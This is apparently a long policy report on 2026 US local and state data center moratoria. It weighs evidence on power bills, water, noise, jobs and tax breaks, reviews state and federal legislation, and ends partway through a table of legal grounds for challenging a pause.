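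The case for exempting the first phase was strong because it was already approved and under construction, and halting it would have invited a claim of vested rights. The second phase had no such approval. Its developer still needed the city to rezone 375 acres, and planning staff had recommended against the rezoning. A week before the council's vote, the planning commission postponed its decision in front of a room full of opponents, according to *TMAPC delays decision on controversial 375-acre ‘Project Anthem’ expansion* (Orr, 2026). The council could have stopped the application for the second phase. The exemption let it continue, though it did not grant approval.

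The developer withdrew the rezoning request days later, before the commission's vote on 1 April. KRMG's *Company behind Project Anthem data center withdraws Phase 2 rezoning request* (2026) reported that, according to the city, the company was still considering its options for the second phase. The moratorium did not apply, so the planners' opposition and the public turnout are more likely explanations for the withdrawal. *Oklahoma Moratoria* describes the exemption as covering one pending zoning case, so a new application might not qualify. On 21 April, officials announced that Project Anthem's developer was Meta.

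The planning office was supposed to report about every 60 days. Five months into the pause it had produced one report, which the Tulsa Flyer (2026) obtained through an open records request. The planners suggested dividing data centers by floor area at 20,000 and 100,000 square feet, as planners in New Orleans did. The largest would have to go in heavier industrial zones. The required distance from homes and other protected uses would rise from 250 to 1,500 feet, twice the distance that Baltimore County's task force proposed.

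Bellis thought the size classes were a good start but wanted the rules to cover water and electricity too. Christian Bengel, whose district includes Project Anthem, voted for the pause but supports hyperscale centers and objected to singling out one industry. He wanted to see Project Anthem's effects before the pause ended. That was a reasonable way to get local evidence, but the project was still under construction, so he could learn little about its long-term power and water use by December.

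By 2 December the council was likely to extend the pause through 2027, although councilors expected to finish the new rules by 31 March, according to Tomlinson (2026), in *Tulsa data center moratorium likely to be extended through 2027*. The original pause would end early if the council adopted new zoning, and the same may apply to the extension. A pause lasting until the end of 2027 would total 21 months, and councilors had thought in March that a year was too long. Broken Arrow, a suburb that had formed a committee to study data centers, had already extended its pause in November, according to Potter (2026), in *Tulsa councilors likely to pass data center moratorium extension*.

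### Oklahoma City's exemption for existing centers

Oklahoma City adopted a pause on 21 April 2026 while planners prepared data center rules for its new municipal code, according to Oklahoma City Free Press' *City Council puts hold on data centers to study electricity, water use*. In May, about 150 data center operators came to a meeting where Mayor David Holt proposed "common-sense exemptions." The council voted 7-2 to exempt existing centers with loads of 75 megawatts or less, according to OK Energy Today's *Oklahoma City offers data center exemptions* (2026).

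That limit is high. A 75-megawatt center uses as much electricity as about 60,000 homes, and CoreSite's whole Denver campus would fall within the limit. But the exemption protects only existing businesses, so developers of new large projects still have to wait. On 10 November the council voted unanimously to extend the pause on large projects through December 2027, according to *City Council extends pause on new data centers through end of 2027* (Fieldcamp, 2026).

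## Power bills, water, noise and land: what the evidence says

Boards writing rules during their moratoria have to rely mostly on evidence from places where large data centers already operate. Research on electric bills is plentiful but conflicting, and there is much less on noise and health.

### How one large customer changes other people's bills

An electric bill covers fuel, power plants, and the lines that deliver the power. Much of this cost is fixed, so a utility has to recover it however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours. It must charge an average of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A data center with a constant demand of about 230 megawatts would buy another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing plants and lines can serve it, the charge falls to 5 cents. If the utility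 has to spend another $180 million a year on new equipment and spreads that cost over all its customers, the charge rises to 6.5 cents.

A large customer can also raise wholesale prices. Grid operators generally run the cheapest plants first, so extra demand brings in more expensive ones, which then set the price for everyone. Some regions hold capacity auctions, which pay plant owners to be available when demand peaks. If demand grows faster than developers can build plants, capacity prices rise even for households that use no more power than before.

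### Studies that found lower rates

In October 2025, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, and the consulting firm Brattle Group published a comparison of states. From 2019 to 2024, inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the states where demand grew fastest and generally rose where demand shrank, according to *AI for AI* (2026), a modeling study of the Texas power market. This correlation doesn't prove that growth lowered prices, because data center developers may choose states with cheap power.

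Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to isolate the effect of data centers on electricity rates. They looked for a factor that influences where data centers go but has no other connection to electricity prices, and chose the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. They then measured how rates responded to the part of data center growth predicted by the highway plan. A 10 percent increase in data center capacity lowered residential rates by about 0.4 percent. The average customer lived in a state where capacity grew by 160 percent from 2019 to 2024, which implies a 6 percent reduction.

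Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by utilities. Their method assumes that, after accounting for population and economic output, the highway plan affects rates only through data centers. That is hard to prove, since highways also attract factories and warehouses. The plan is also a fairly weak predictor of data centers, although a statistical test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase.

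These results weaken the claim, in the December 2025 letter to Congress, that data centers caused most of the rise in rates between 2021 and 2024. Rates rose by about 5.2 percent a year in that period, slightly less than consumer prices excluding food and energy. California had one of the steepest increases, largely because of wildfire costs. In Virginia, where data centers use more than 20 percent of the electricity, the increase was close to average.

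The past may be a poor guide, however. *AI for AI* points out that the Berkeley Lab comparison covers years of modest growth, when the grid had spare capacity. Watten and colleagues also warn that supply limits could reverse their result. Data centers used about 4.5 percent of US electricity in 2024, and Berkeley Lab now expects 9.5 to 15 percent by 2030, according to E&E News' *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*.

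### Studies that found higher rates

*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared utilities instead of states. It linked each utility's prices and investments to the arrival of data centers from 2010 to 2024, and found that a new center raised average rates by 2.7 percent and residential rates by 2.1 percent. The average increase was 5.6 percent at investor-owned utilities, which earn a regulated return on what they build. Prices rose less where utilities made better use of existing equipment.

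Rutgers researchers (2026) found a smaller effect. Monthly bills were $2.09 higher in ZIP codes with a data center, on an average bill of about $164. When the researchers compared only places that had similar bills beforehand, the difference fell to $0.90 and was no longer statistically significant. Comparing ZIP codes is a weak test because utilities set rates across their whole territory, so customers in ZIP codes without a data center also pay any increase.

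Energy Analytics estimates in *Don't Blame the Data Centers* that wholesale electricity prices rise by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after a data center enters a grid zone. If a utility passed on the full increase, an average home would pay about $36 more a year. Retail rates can take longer to rise. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* that local electricity prices rose only some time after data centers arrived.

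Watten and Meeks both use data that run to 2024, so timing alone can't explain why their findings conflict. One explanation is that a statewide average can hide an increase at a single utility. Both teams agree that spare capacity matters, because a new customer costs little to serve when the plants and wires are already there.

### The cost of capacity in the PJM region

Spare capacity is disappearing in PJM, the grid that serves more than 65 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market*, a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) cite a forecast that summer peak demand will grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 by 2030, largely because of data centers. They also describe obstacles to building new plants fast enough.

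The best cost estimates come from Monitoring Analytics, the grid's independent market monitor. It attributed $6.5 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the December 2025 capacity auction to data centers, Utility Dive reported. About $6.2 billion of that was for data centers that had not yet been built, so customers may pay for demand that never appears. Over the last four auctions, data centers accounted for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total cost, or 46 percent, according to Utility Dive.

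These costs have begun to reach customers. Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the wholesale cost of power from January to July 2026 at $116.53 per megawatt-hour, and estimates it would have been $106.05 without data centers' effect on capacity prices. The $10.48 difference would add about $110 a year to an average home's bill if the utility passed it all on. The true effect is probably larger, because the estimate leaves out any increase in energy and transmission prices, as Utility Dive (2026) noted.

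Data centers don't explain most of the recent jump in PJM's prices. The wholesale cost rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour from the same months of 2025, and energy prices accounted for $24 of that. In the first half of the year, nearly half of the increase in real-time energy prices came from penalty prices that apply when power lines reach their limits, many of them during a January storm. Another third came mainly from fuel.

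PJM covers Maryland and most of Ohio, but only a corner of Michigan and none of Georgia, so its costs are not evidence for every place that adopted a pause. A local pause also does little to limit local bills, because a Maryland county that keeps a data center out still shares the capacity costs if the developer builds elsewhere in PJM's region.

### A forecast for Texas

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if developers built all 371 data centers announced in Texas, a total of 38.9 gigawatts, by 2030. Residential costs would rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour from May to October, or $16.40 in a month when a home uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices account for 68 percent of the increase and new transmission for the rest. The increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents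 per kilowatt-hour depending on the weather.

Many of these projects will never be built, but that might reduce the increase less than one would expect. With only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase falls from 1.12 cents to 0.67. Location also matters. Without new infrastructure, a 5-gigawatt load near Houston would leave 34.5 gigawatt-hours of demand unmet in a season, while the same load at Childress, in the Texas Panhandle, would leave about 540 times as much.

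If developers could build gas plants beside the data centers, the residential increase would fall to 0.92 cents. But the data centers' neighbors would also be exposed to the plants' exhaust and noise, so lowering bills across the state could make conditions near the site worse.

### What a large-load tariff does

A large-load tariff mainly protects other customers if a data center closes or uses less power than planned. Without a tariff, those customers would have to pay for the equipment the utility built to serve the data center, Michigan Public (2025) explained. In November 2025 Michigan's regulators approved a tariff for Consumers Energy, one of the state's two main electric utilities. It applies to customers of at least 100 megawatts, including those that reach that total by combining sites of at least 20 megawatts, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves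 terms of service between Consumers Energy and data centers* (2025). Consumers Energy had only one customer that large.

The customer must sign a contract for at least 15 years and pay for 80 percent of its contracted capacity whether it uses the power or not. If it leaves early, it owes the minimum monthly bill for every month left in the contract. Planet Detroit reported that the customer must normally post collateral equal to half of that exit fee. A bankruptcy could therefore leave the other half unpaid. The National Law Review says a customer can have up to five years to reach its full demand.

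DTE's contract for the Saline Township data center lasts 19 years and has the same 80 percent minimum, compared with five years and 50 to 60 percent under the utility's general rate, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025).

These terms deal with abandoned equipment but not higher wholesale prices, which Zhou and colleagues expect to be the larger cost in Texas. The Michigan commission also left how to divide costs between data centers and other customers to be decided in later rate cases.

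The concern that data centers raise power bills is well supported in PJM, and reasonable in Texas if demand grows as fast as developers plan. Elsewhere, the effect on bills depends on how much spare capacity the utility has and who pays for new equipment. Data centers' role in the nationwide rise in rates before 2025 is overstated.

### Water: testing Almira Township's figures

Almira Township, in northwest Michigan, adopted a six-month pause on 28 January 2026 by five votes to none. Unlike Marengo's general recitals, *An Ordinance Imposing a Moratorium on Applications* (2026) includes figures. It states that a hyperscale data center can use up to five million gallons of water a day, as much as 50,000 residents use, or almost 13 times the township's population of 3,873. All the residents depend on groundwater.

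The arithmetic is correct. Five million gallons divided among 50,000 people is 100 gallons each, a reasonable figure for household use, and 50,000 is 12.9 times 3,873. But five million gallons is the upper end for the most water-intensive centers. The University of Michigan guide cites an estimate that all US data centers directly consumed 17 billion gallons in 2023, or about 47 million a day. Ten centers using five million gallons every day would have exceeded that total, and the US has well over a thousand data centers. Many of those are small, and the industry has grown since 2023, but most hyperscale centers must use far less than Almira's figure.

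Recent proposals also fall well below Almira's figure. The data center in Augusta Township, Michigan, is projected to use 1 million gallons a day, a fifth as much. The estimate for the University of Michigan's center and Sailfish's request in Hood County, Texas, are lower still. These figures are estimates for unbuilt projects.

Evaporative cooling uses the most water on hot days, when lawns and farms need it too, so a utility has to size its pumps and pipes for the daily maximum. The yearly average matters more for whether an aquifer can recover. A board should ask for both figures, and for the amount needed to fill the cooling system. Sailfish requested a one-time fill equal to about 21 months of its daily use.

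Closed-loop and air cooling eliminate most of the water use at the site but require more electricity, and many power plants need water. In 2023, generating electricity for data centers used 211 billion gallons of water, about 12 times what the data centers used directly. That water rarely comes from the community that hosts the data center, so a township that requires closed-loop cooling could protect its own wells but increase demand for water near a power plant elsewhere.

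Almira's board also feared that warm discharge would harm brown trout and cisco, which need cold water. This risk depends on the cooling system too. Closed-loop systems discharge very little, and water that evaporates doesn't return to a stream. But evaporative systems still produce some wastewater, which can contain chemicals that control bacteria and which a small treatment plant may struggle to handle. Michigan requires a permit to discharge wastewater into lakes, streams or groundwater.

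State rules also offer some protection for the water supply. Michigan requires prior approval for pumps that can withdraw 70 gallons a minute, and reviewers check the effect on nearby streams. Five million gallons a day is about 3,500 a minute, enough to require a further permit. The state's tax exemption for the largest data centers requires municipal water, so a developer that relied on its own wells would lose the exemption.

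Alvarez and colleagues found that withdrawals by public water systems rose, and stayed higher, in counties that gained data centers. Their estimates include water for the extra homes and businesses that come with growth, so they don't isolate the water used for cooling. Whether water is a concern depends on the site. Almira's figure of five million gallons is too high for a typical data center. That amount would overwhelm Almira, but it is only about half a percent of peak demand on the Detroit area's regional water system.

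### Noise, generators and health

Noise is one of the main complaints about existing data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, according to the University of Michigan guide. Cooling equipment makes noise day and night. Loudoun officials also found that low-frequency sound bothered some people even when they could not hear it.

Ordinary noise limits can miss low-frequency hum because most use A-weighted decibels, a scale based on human hearing that gives little weight to low frequencies. A data center could meet a limit of 55 decibels and still produce a hum that people notice indoors. Separate limits for low frequencies would address this better.

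Noise falls with distance, which is why so many of the draft rules include setbacks. Sound from a small source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Planners in Tulsa proposed a distance of 1,500 feet. Noise there would be nearly 10 decibels lower than at 500 feet, which most people hear as about half as loud. The reduction is smaller near a long building with many fans, and walls block low frequencies less well than high ones.

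Most of the air pollution associated with data centers comes from the power plants that supply them, usually somewhere else. When a center runs on grid power, its backup generators are the main local source. They run during tests and outages, so their yearly emissions depend on how many there are and how long their permits let them run. Michigan normally exempts small emergency engines from air permits, but the exemption ends if a site's combined emissions pass set limits, such as 40 tons of nitrogen oxides or 10 tons of fine particles a year, so a large campus with dozens of generators can't avoid review by counting each one separately. An on-site gas plant that runs every day, like the one planned for Comanche Circle, is a much larger source.

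Researchers have done few studies of the health of people who live beside data centers. Complaints show that the noise is a nuisance, but not how many people it affects or whether it makes them ill. Concern about noise is well supported where homes are close to cooling equipment. The risk from generators depends on the site, and it is too early to judge the broader health claims.

### Farmland, jobs and tax revenue

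Data centers will take up a tiny share of the land in any state, but they can change a single township. A standard Michigan township covers 36 square miles, or about 23,000 acres. The 575-acre Saline site is about 2.5 percent of that, and the more than 1,000 acres proposed in Howell Township would be over 4 percent. Construction can remove topsoil and compact the soil that remains, which makes it hard to farm the land again. The fear of losing farmland is overstated for the country as a whole but well supported in places that attract several large projects.

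Research on jobs has improved since the first pauses. In Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places that got a large data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. Counties with data centers were already growing faster than others, so a simple comparison, which some industry-sponsored reports use, overstates the centers' effect. Bahar and Wright found that employment in data processing rose by 56 percent over ten years, but from a small base, so a typical county gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent.

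Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, though these findings don't make the companies look good. The home price result weakens the argument that data centers lower property values across a whole county, but it doesn't rule out losses for the houses next door.

According to Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?*, Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found larger average gains, including a 3.5 percent rise in county employment and a 5 percent rise in wages. But the employment gains were in metropolitan counties, while rural counties had no measurable increase in jobs or new businesses and only a small drop in unemployment. Rural data centers often employ fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in specialized services from elsewhere. Most of the Michigan townships that paused are rural or on the edge of a metropolitan area, so they are unlikely to see the average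 gains.

Property tax is usually a stronger argument for a data center than jobs, but the revenue is uneven. Michigan values servers for tax purposes at 60 percent of their cost in the first year and 8 percent by the seventh. Equipment that cost $1 billion would therefore drop from $600 million in value to $80 million unless the operator replaced it. Replacements restore some of the value, but a township can't budget around their timing. Industry estimates, such as the one for a campus like Landover in Maryland, hold only if the developer finishes the project and officials don't waive the tax.

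Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in fiscal year 2025. In Michigan, a developer that buys the minimum $250 million of equipment saves about $15 million on that purchase alone, or $500,000 for each of the 30 jobs it must create.

Bahar and Wright's figures suggest that developers of hyperscale centers would often have built in the same state without incentives. State incentives equal only about 2 percent of construction investment in the counties that host these centers, and developers choose sites mainly for power, land and fiber. Supporters' argument that a state loses nothing if the developer would otherwise have gone elsewhere therefore often doesn't apply. Incentives matter far more to centers that rent space to other companies, where they equal 62 percent of investment, but those centers bring fewer jobs.

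The complaint that data centers create few permanent jobs is well supported, especially in rural areas. Whether local taxpayers benefit financially depends on the site and the terms of the deal. A township can gain overall from property tax even when the state loses money on the sales tax exemption, which gives local and state officials different reasons to want the same project.

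## What states and Congress did

State legislators began introducing moratorium bills around the time of the February votes, but none had become law by early December 2026. Governors imposed the two statewide pauses that took effect, in New York and Texas. Legislatures did pass narrower laws on electricity costs and tax breaks.

### The first statewide bills

On 26 February, Republicans and Democrats in the Michigan House introduced three bills to pause approvals of new "enterprise" data centers until 1 April 2027. "Enterprise" is the state tax law's term for large data centers. WKAR reported that Representative Dylan Wegela's bill would have stopped the Public Service Commission from issuing approvals. The commission approves special power contracts, such as DTE's for the data center in Saline Township, so the bill could have delayed a project that already had zoning approval.

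Wegela did not expect the package to pass easily and said he wanted to force a debate about utilities and siting. Governor Gretchen Whitmer had supported bringing data centers to Michigan, so she might have vetoed it. The bills do not appear to have passed. A statewide pause would have given townships about a year to write rules without defending their own moratoria in court.

Georgia's House Bill 1059 would have barred local governments from permitting data centers of any size until December 2028, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* (2026). The ban would have lasted nearly three years, while many Georgia counties were adopting pauses of six months or less. It would also have overruled counties that wanted a data center, such as Coweta, which approved Project Sail in April. The bill had not advanced by June, and the legislature had already adjourned for the year.

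New York, South Dakota and Oklahoma also had early moratorium bills, according to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation. In March it counted 14 bills in 11 states, with proposed pauses ranging from three months in Illinois to four years in Vermont. None had passed its first chamber.

### The vetoes in Maine and Vermont

In April, Maine's legislature became the first to pass a statewide moratorium. The bill, LD 307, would have stopped state and local agencies from accepting applications for new data centers of at least 20 megawatts until 1 November 2027 (Bloomberg Government, *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*, 2026). During the pause, a state council would have studied data centers' effects on the grid, electric bills, air and water (Reuters, *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill*, 2026). Governor Janet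 Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill on 24 April.

Mills supported a pause in principle but objected to the bill because it had no exemption for a $550 million data center planned at the former Androscoggin paper mill in Jay. The mill accounted for an estimated 22 percent of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023. *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, published by the governor's office, puts the expected jobs at more than 800 during construction and at least 100 afterward. The developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water and electrical infrastructure, which Mills thought would avoid the harms that worried legislators.

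Her case for an exemption was fairly strong. The project was under contract and had several permits, and Denver and Tulsa let projects continue if construction had begun. LD 307 also applied to local agencies, so the town of Jay could not have approved the project on its own. A statewide pause protects towns that don't want data centers, but it also prevents willing towns from approving them.

Legislators failed to override the veto, according to ION Analytics (2026), a financial news and data company. Maine therefore got no moratorium, although Governor Mills and the legislature both favored one. Mills said she would create the council by executive order. She also signed LD 713, which excludes data centers from the state's business development tax incentives.

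In Vermont, Governor Phil Scott vetoed another data center bill, H.727, on 28 May. He argued that the state already had rules to address concerns about data centers and that the bill could drive jobs elsewhere, according to VermontBiz's *Scott vetoes data center bill H.727* (2026). The next day, the House voted 83-52 to override the veto, seven votes short of the required two-thirds. *Governor Scott’s misguided data-center veto* (James, 2026), a legislator's defense of the bill, describes it as protection against the financial and environmental effects of large AI data centers. H.727 appears to have been a set of regulations, although ION Analytics counts it as a moratorium. Vermont's four-year moratorium was a separate bill, S.205.

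### New York's bill and the governor's order

On 4 June, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill that summer, but on 14 July she issued Executive Order No. 62, a narrower pause that took effect immediately. The title of the law firm Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) refers to this order, not the bill.

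| | The legislature's bill | Hochul's order |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest center covered | 20 MW | 50 MW |
| What it pauses | State permits for new large centers | Discretionary permits from the Department of Environmental Conservation |
| Length | One year | Until the state finishes an environmental study |
| Who does the study | Department of Environmental Conservation | Department of Public Service |
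| Status in early December | Passed but not signed | In force |

A developer can avoid Hochul's pause by keeping a data center just under 50 megawatts, but would still have to wait under the bill. A 50-megawatt center uses as much electricity as about 40,000 homes, and a 20-megawatt center uses as much as about 16,000.

The order covers new centers and expansions, but not projects whose permit applications the state had already accepted as complete. It also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research. The pause applies to state permits but not local ones, according to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, so developers can seek local zoning approval during the pause, and a town that wants to block a project at that stage has to use its own powers.

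Hochul has said the study will take about a year, but the order contains no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). If the study runs late, the pause will continue.

The bill would also impose requirements that the order does not. Developers would have to hold a public hearing in the host community, with 30 days' notice, and disclose their expected energy use, water use, wastewater and financial benefits. Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class. A later governor could withdraw the order but could not repeal these requirements without the legislature.

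In November, after Hochul won re-election, a coalition of environmental and other advocacy groups was still asking her to sign the bill before the end of the year (NY Renews' *Gov Hochul* (2026)). On 2 December, the bill had not yet reached her desk (Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026)). Supporters rallied that day.

### How many states considered a moratorium

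In the most detailed count, the National Conference of State Legislatures had recorded moratorium bills in 15 states by July 2026. The North Dakota Legislature's *Other States' Regulations on Data Center Development* (2026), a memorandum for legislators, reports the results.

| Outcome | Number of states | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 15 | Includes all the states below |
| Recorded as failed by July | 6 | Maryland, Minnesota, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, South Dakota, Wisconsin |
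| Passed by the legislature and vetoed | 1 | Maine |
| Passed by the legislature, still unsigned in early December | 1 | New York |
| Signed into law | 0 | None |

At least 16 states had moratorium bills. The memorandum names 14 of the 15 it counts, omitting Michigan and Illinois, which both had bills. The count of six failures is also too low because it leaves out Vermont, whose two-year legislative term ended on 29 May without a moratorium. In August, McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) still put the number of states with moratorium bills at "at least 15."

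### What Texas halted

On 3 August, or 10 August by some accounts, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking to connect to the state's main power grid. He assigned it to the Public Utility Commission and the grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), no project could move forward until the audit was complete, and any that failed to comply would be denied a connection.

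The order halts new grid connections. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* (2026) notes that it does not affect data centers already operating. It also does not change local zoning or a county's power to approve plans. "Moratorium" fairly describes the order's effect on large centers that need grid power, because they cannot open without a connection. But the order is not a general ban on building, as the law firm Jones Day notes in the title of *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026).

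Lawyers initially described the order's terms differently. DLA Piper understood it to mean that no project could proceed until the whole audit was complete (*Texas data center directive pauses ERCOT grid-connection progress pending audit*, 2026). According to the law firm Seyfarth, the governor's office said on 6 August that the order paused pending requests until each project passed the audit, which might have let some projects go ahead early. The difference mattered less after ERCOT announced that it would approve no large data centers until after the November elections (Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*).

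ERCOT had requests for more than 474 gigawatts of power, over five times its grid's record demand. About 90 percent of the new requests came from data centers. Their share was roughly 11 times the 38.9 gigawatts in the study of announced Texas data centers, so many of the requests were probably speculative or duplicates. An audit could help ERCOT identify the serious ones. It was due to cover 250 to 300 projects, most of them data centers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Abbott’s data center construction pause will take ‘several months’*.

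Each developer had to disclose:

- who owns and controls the project
- its tax breaks and other public financial help
- its expected electricity use and any power it would generate itself
- its water use, water sources and cooling system
- its plans to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors.

Hood County's commissioners had asked for some of this information in their February resolution. The ownership requirement could also reduce the secrecy that had frustrated local officials, but only if the state publishes the answers.

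ERCOT suspended "Batch Zero," its first attempt to study large connection requests as a group, on the day of Abbott's order. *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026) reported that ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December. It isn't clear whether it has. *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (Rains, 2026) reported that state environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits by 18 November, so the halt had affected more than grid connections.

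The order was a sharp change for Abbott, who had supported data center development as recently as 2025, according to The Real Deal's *Greg Abbott Recommends Texas Regulate Data Centers* (2026). In June he had directed the utility commission to make data centers pay for all the electric infrastructure they need. But in September the commission adopted softer connection rules than it had proposed in March, dropping a nonrefundable fee and giving developers more time to meet deadlines, according to DiGangi's *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (2026). The fee would have discouraged speculative requests, one of the problems the audit was supposed to address.

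The Texas legislature meets in January 2027, when the commission will probably ask for more authority over data centers, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Legislators could then turn some of Abbott's temporary demands into permanent rules. They could also decide how much power counties have, which his order did not change.

### Laws on electricity costs

Legislatures were more willing to regulate who pays for a data center's power than to stop construction. The North Dakota memorandum describes these laws from 2026:

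| State | Law | Applies to | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | SB 270 | Centers of 150 MW or more | Power contracts must recover the added costs from the data center and benefit other customers |
| Florida | SB 484 | Large-scale centers | Utilities cannot shift data center costs to homes and small businesses |
| Nebraska | LB 1010 | Data centers and other large electricity users | Annual reporting; data centers must sign community benefit agreements and pay to dismantle their facilities |
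| Oklahoma | HB 2992 | Customers of 75 MW or more | Separate rates and service terms of at least 10 years |
| South Dakota | SB 135 | Centers of 10 MW or more | Data centers must cover utilities' costs, even if they leave or cut their use |
| Tennessee | HB 1847 | Existing and proposed centers | Data centers must pay the full cost of the infrastructure they need |

The thresholds vary widely. A 100-megawatt data center falls under the South Dakota and Oklahoma laws but is too small for Alabama's. New Jersey's governor signed three more bills in July, including one that creates a separate rate-setting process for data centers, according to readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), a press release from supporters of New York's moratorium.

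Like Michigan's large-load tariff, most of these laws do little about wholesale prices. Tennessee goes somewhat further by requiring utilities to state in writing, before raising rates, that data centers did not cause the increase. That may be hard to prove, because fuel, storms and aging equipment also affect rates.

### Tax breaks and secrecy

As of July, at least 38 states offered tax incentives specifically for data centers. Legislators in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict them in 2026, but such bills passed in only eight, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research organization in Washington. Maine was the only state to repeal all its data center incentives, through LD 713. Some legislatures considered opposite approaches at once. New Hampshire's, for example, had both a bill to pause data centers and a bill to create new incentives for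 them.

The cost of data center tax exemptions gives states a reason to reconsider them. According to CBPP, ten states each lose more than $100 million a year, and Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion. At least 14 states don't disclose the cost. If the Brookings analysis is right, a state could end its exemption without losing many hyperscale projects. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington considered tightening eligibility for future centers while preserving it for existing ones.

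Most bills against non-disclosure agreements stalled, failing to advance in nine states, including Georgia, Illinois and Maryland. Delaware's legislature passed a bill on 24 June that would prohibit state and local governments from signing agreements that keep information about large data centers from the public. It was awaiting the governor's decision in July. Bills in Michigan and Ohio would fine officials up to $1,000 for signing such agreements, and Ohio's would also void the agreements.

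Other states required disclosure at certain stages. Florida's law makes development agreements public after 12 months, which may be too late for residents who want to influence a zoning vote. Oklahoma requires a large electricity customer to notify the county and adjoining landowners within 60 days of buying land. That could give neighbors earlier warning, but the developer can still buy the site before notifying them.

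### Laws on local authority

Most states left zoning to local governments. South Dakota went further with SB 135, which bars the state from limiting local governments' power to restrict or prohibit data centers. Florida's SB 484 lets communities refuse projects or set stricter standards than the state's. Some bills elsewhere offered guidance to local governments adopting their own pauses, according to Tech Policy Press' *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*.

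Few states had laws restricting local moratoria, though Texas limited city moratoria in 2025. The statewide moratorium bills would also have limited local authority, by stopping counties and towns from approving projects they wanted.

Two Michigan bills, HB 6137 and SB 1050, would bar permits and grid connections for a data center until the local government signed a community benefit agreement with the developer. The agreement would have to address matters such as local hiring, water use and the cost of upgrading infrastructure. This would put local governments in an unusually strong position, because a township could hold up a project by refusing to sign, although state zoning law might not allow it to exclude data centers outright. Neither bill appears to have become law.

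### Bills in Congress

Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would prohibit new AI data centers until the country has national safeguards, according to *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (Ryan, 2026). The bill covers centers with a peak draw above 20 megawatts, close to the threshold in Maine and New York, and some smaller ones because of their cooling systems or use. Unlike those states' bills, it has no end date, and the ban would last until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, which could take years.

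Other members of Congress proposed rules on costs instead. The Ratepayer Protection Act, introduced in July, would require states to consider making data centers pay the full cost of the power plants and transmission upgrades they need, but states could reject that standard. The Protecting Ratepayers Act, introduced the same month, would require new and existing data centers to get their electricity and water from independent sources. That would protect ratepayers more, but many existing centers would struggle to comply. None of these bills appears to have reached a floor vote.

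Congress does not appear to have passed any law overriding local data center pauses. President Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws called for federal legislation to preempt many of them, but it excluded state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. In August 2026, members of Congress introduced a Data Center Bill of Rights that would give communities federal authority to reject data centers.

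## How developers and the industry responded, in court and outside it

Neither Congress nor most states overrode local pauses, so developers who objected had to challenge them one place at a time. Several sued in 2026, and the first rulings were split between developers and local governments. The largest technology companies mostly responded with public promises about power bills and water.

### The legal grounds for attacking a pause

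A developer can attack a pause on four main grounds, which lead to different results:

| Ground | What the developer argues | What winning usually brings |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | State law never gave the local government power to adopt a pause | The pause is void |
| Faulty procedure | Officials skipped a required notice, hearing, vote or finding | The pause is void, but officials can adopt it again properly |
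| Vested rights | The project reached a protected stage before the pause | An exemption for that project |
| Taking | The pause took away so much of the property's use that the Constitution requires payment | Money |

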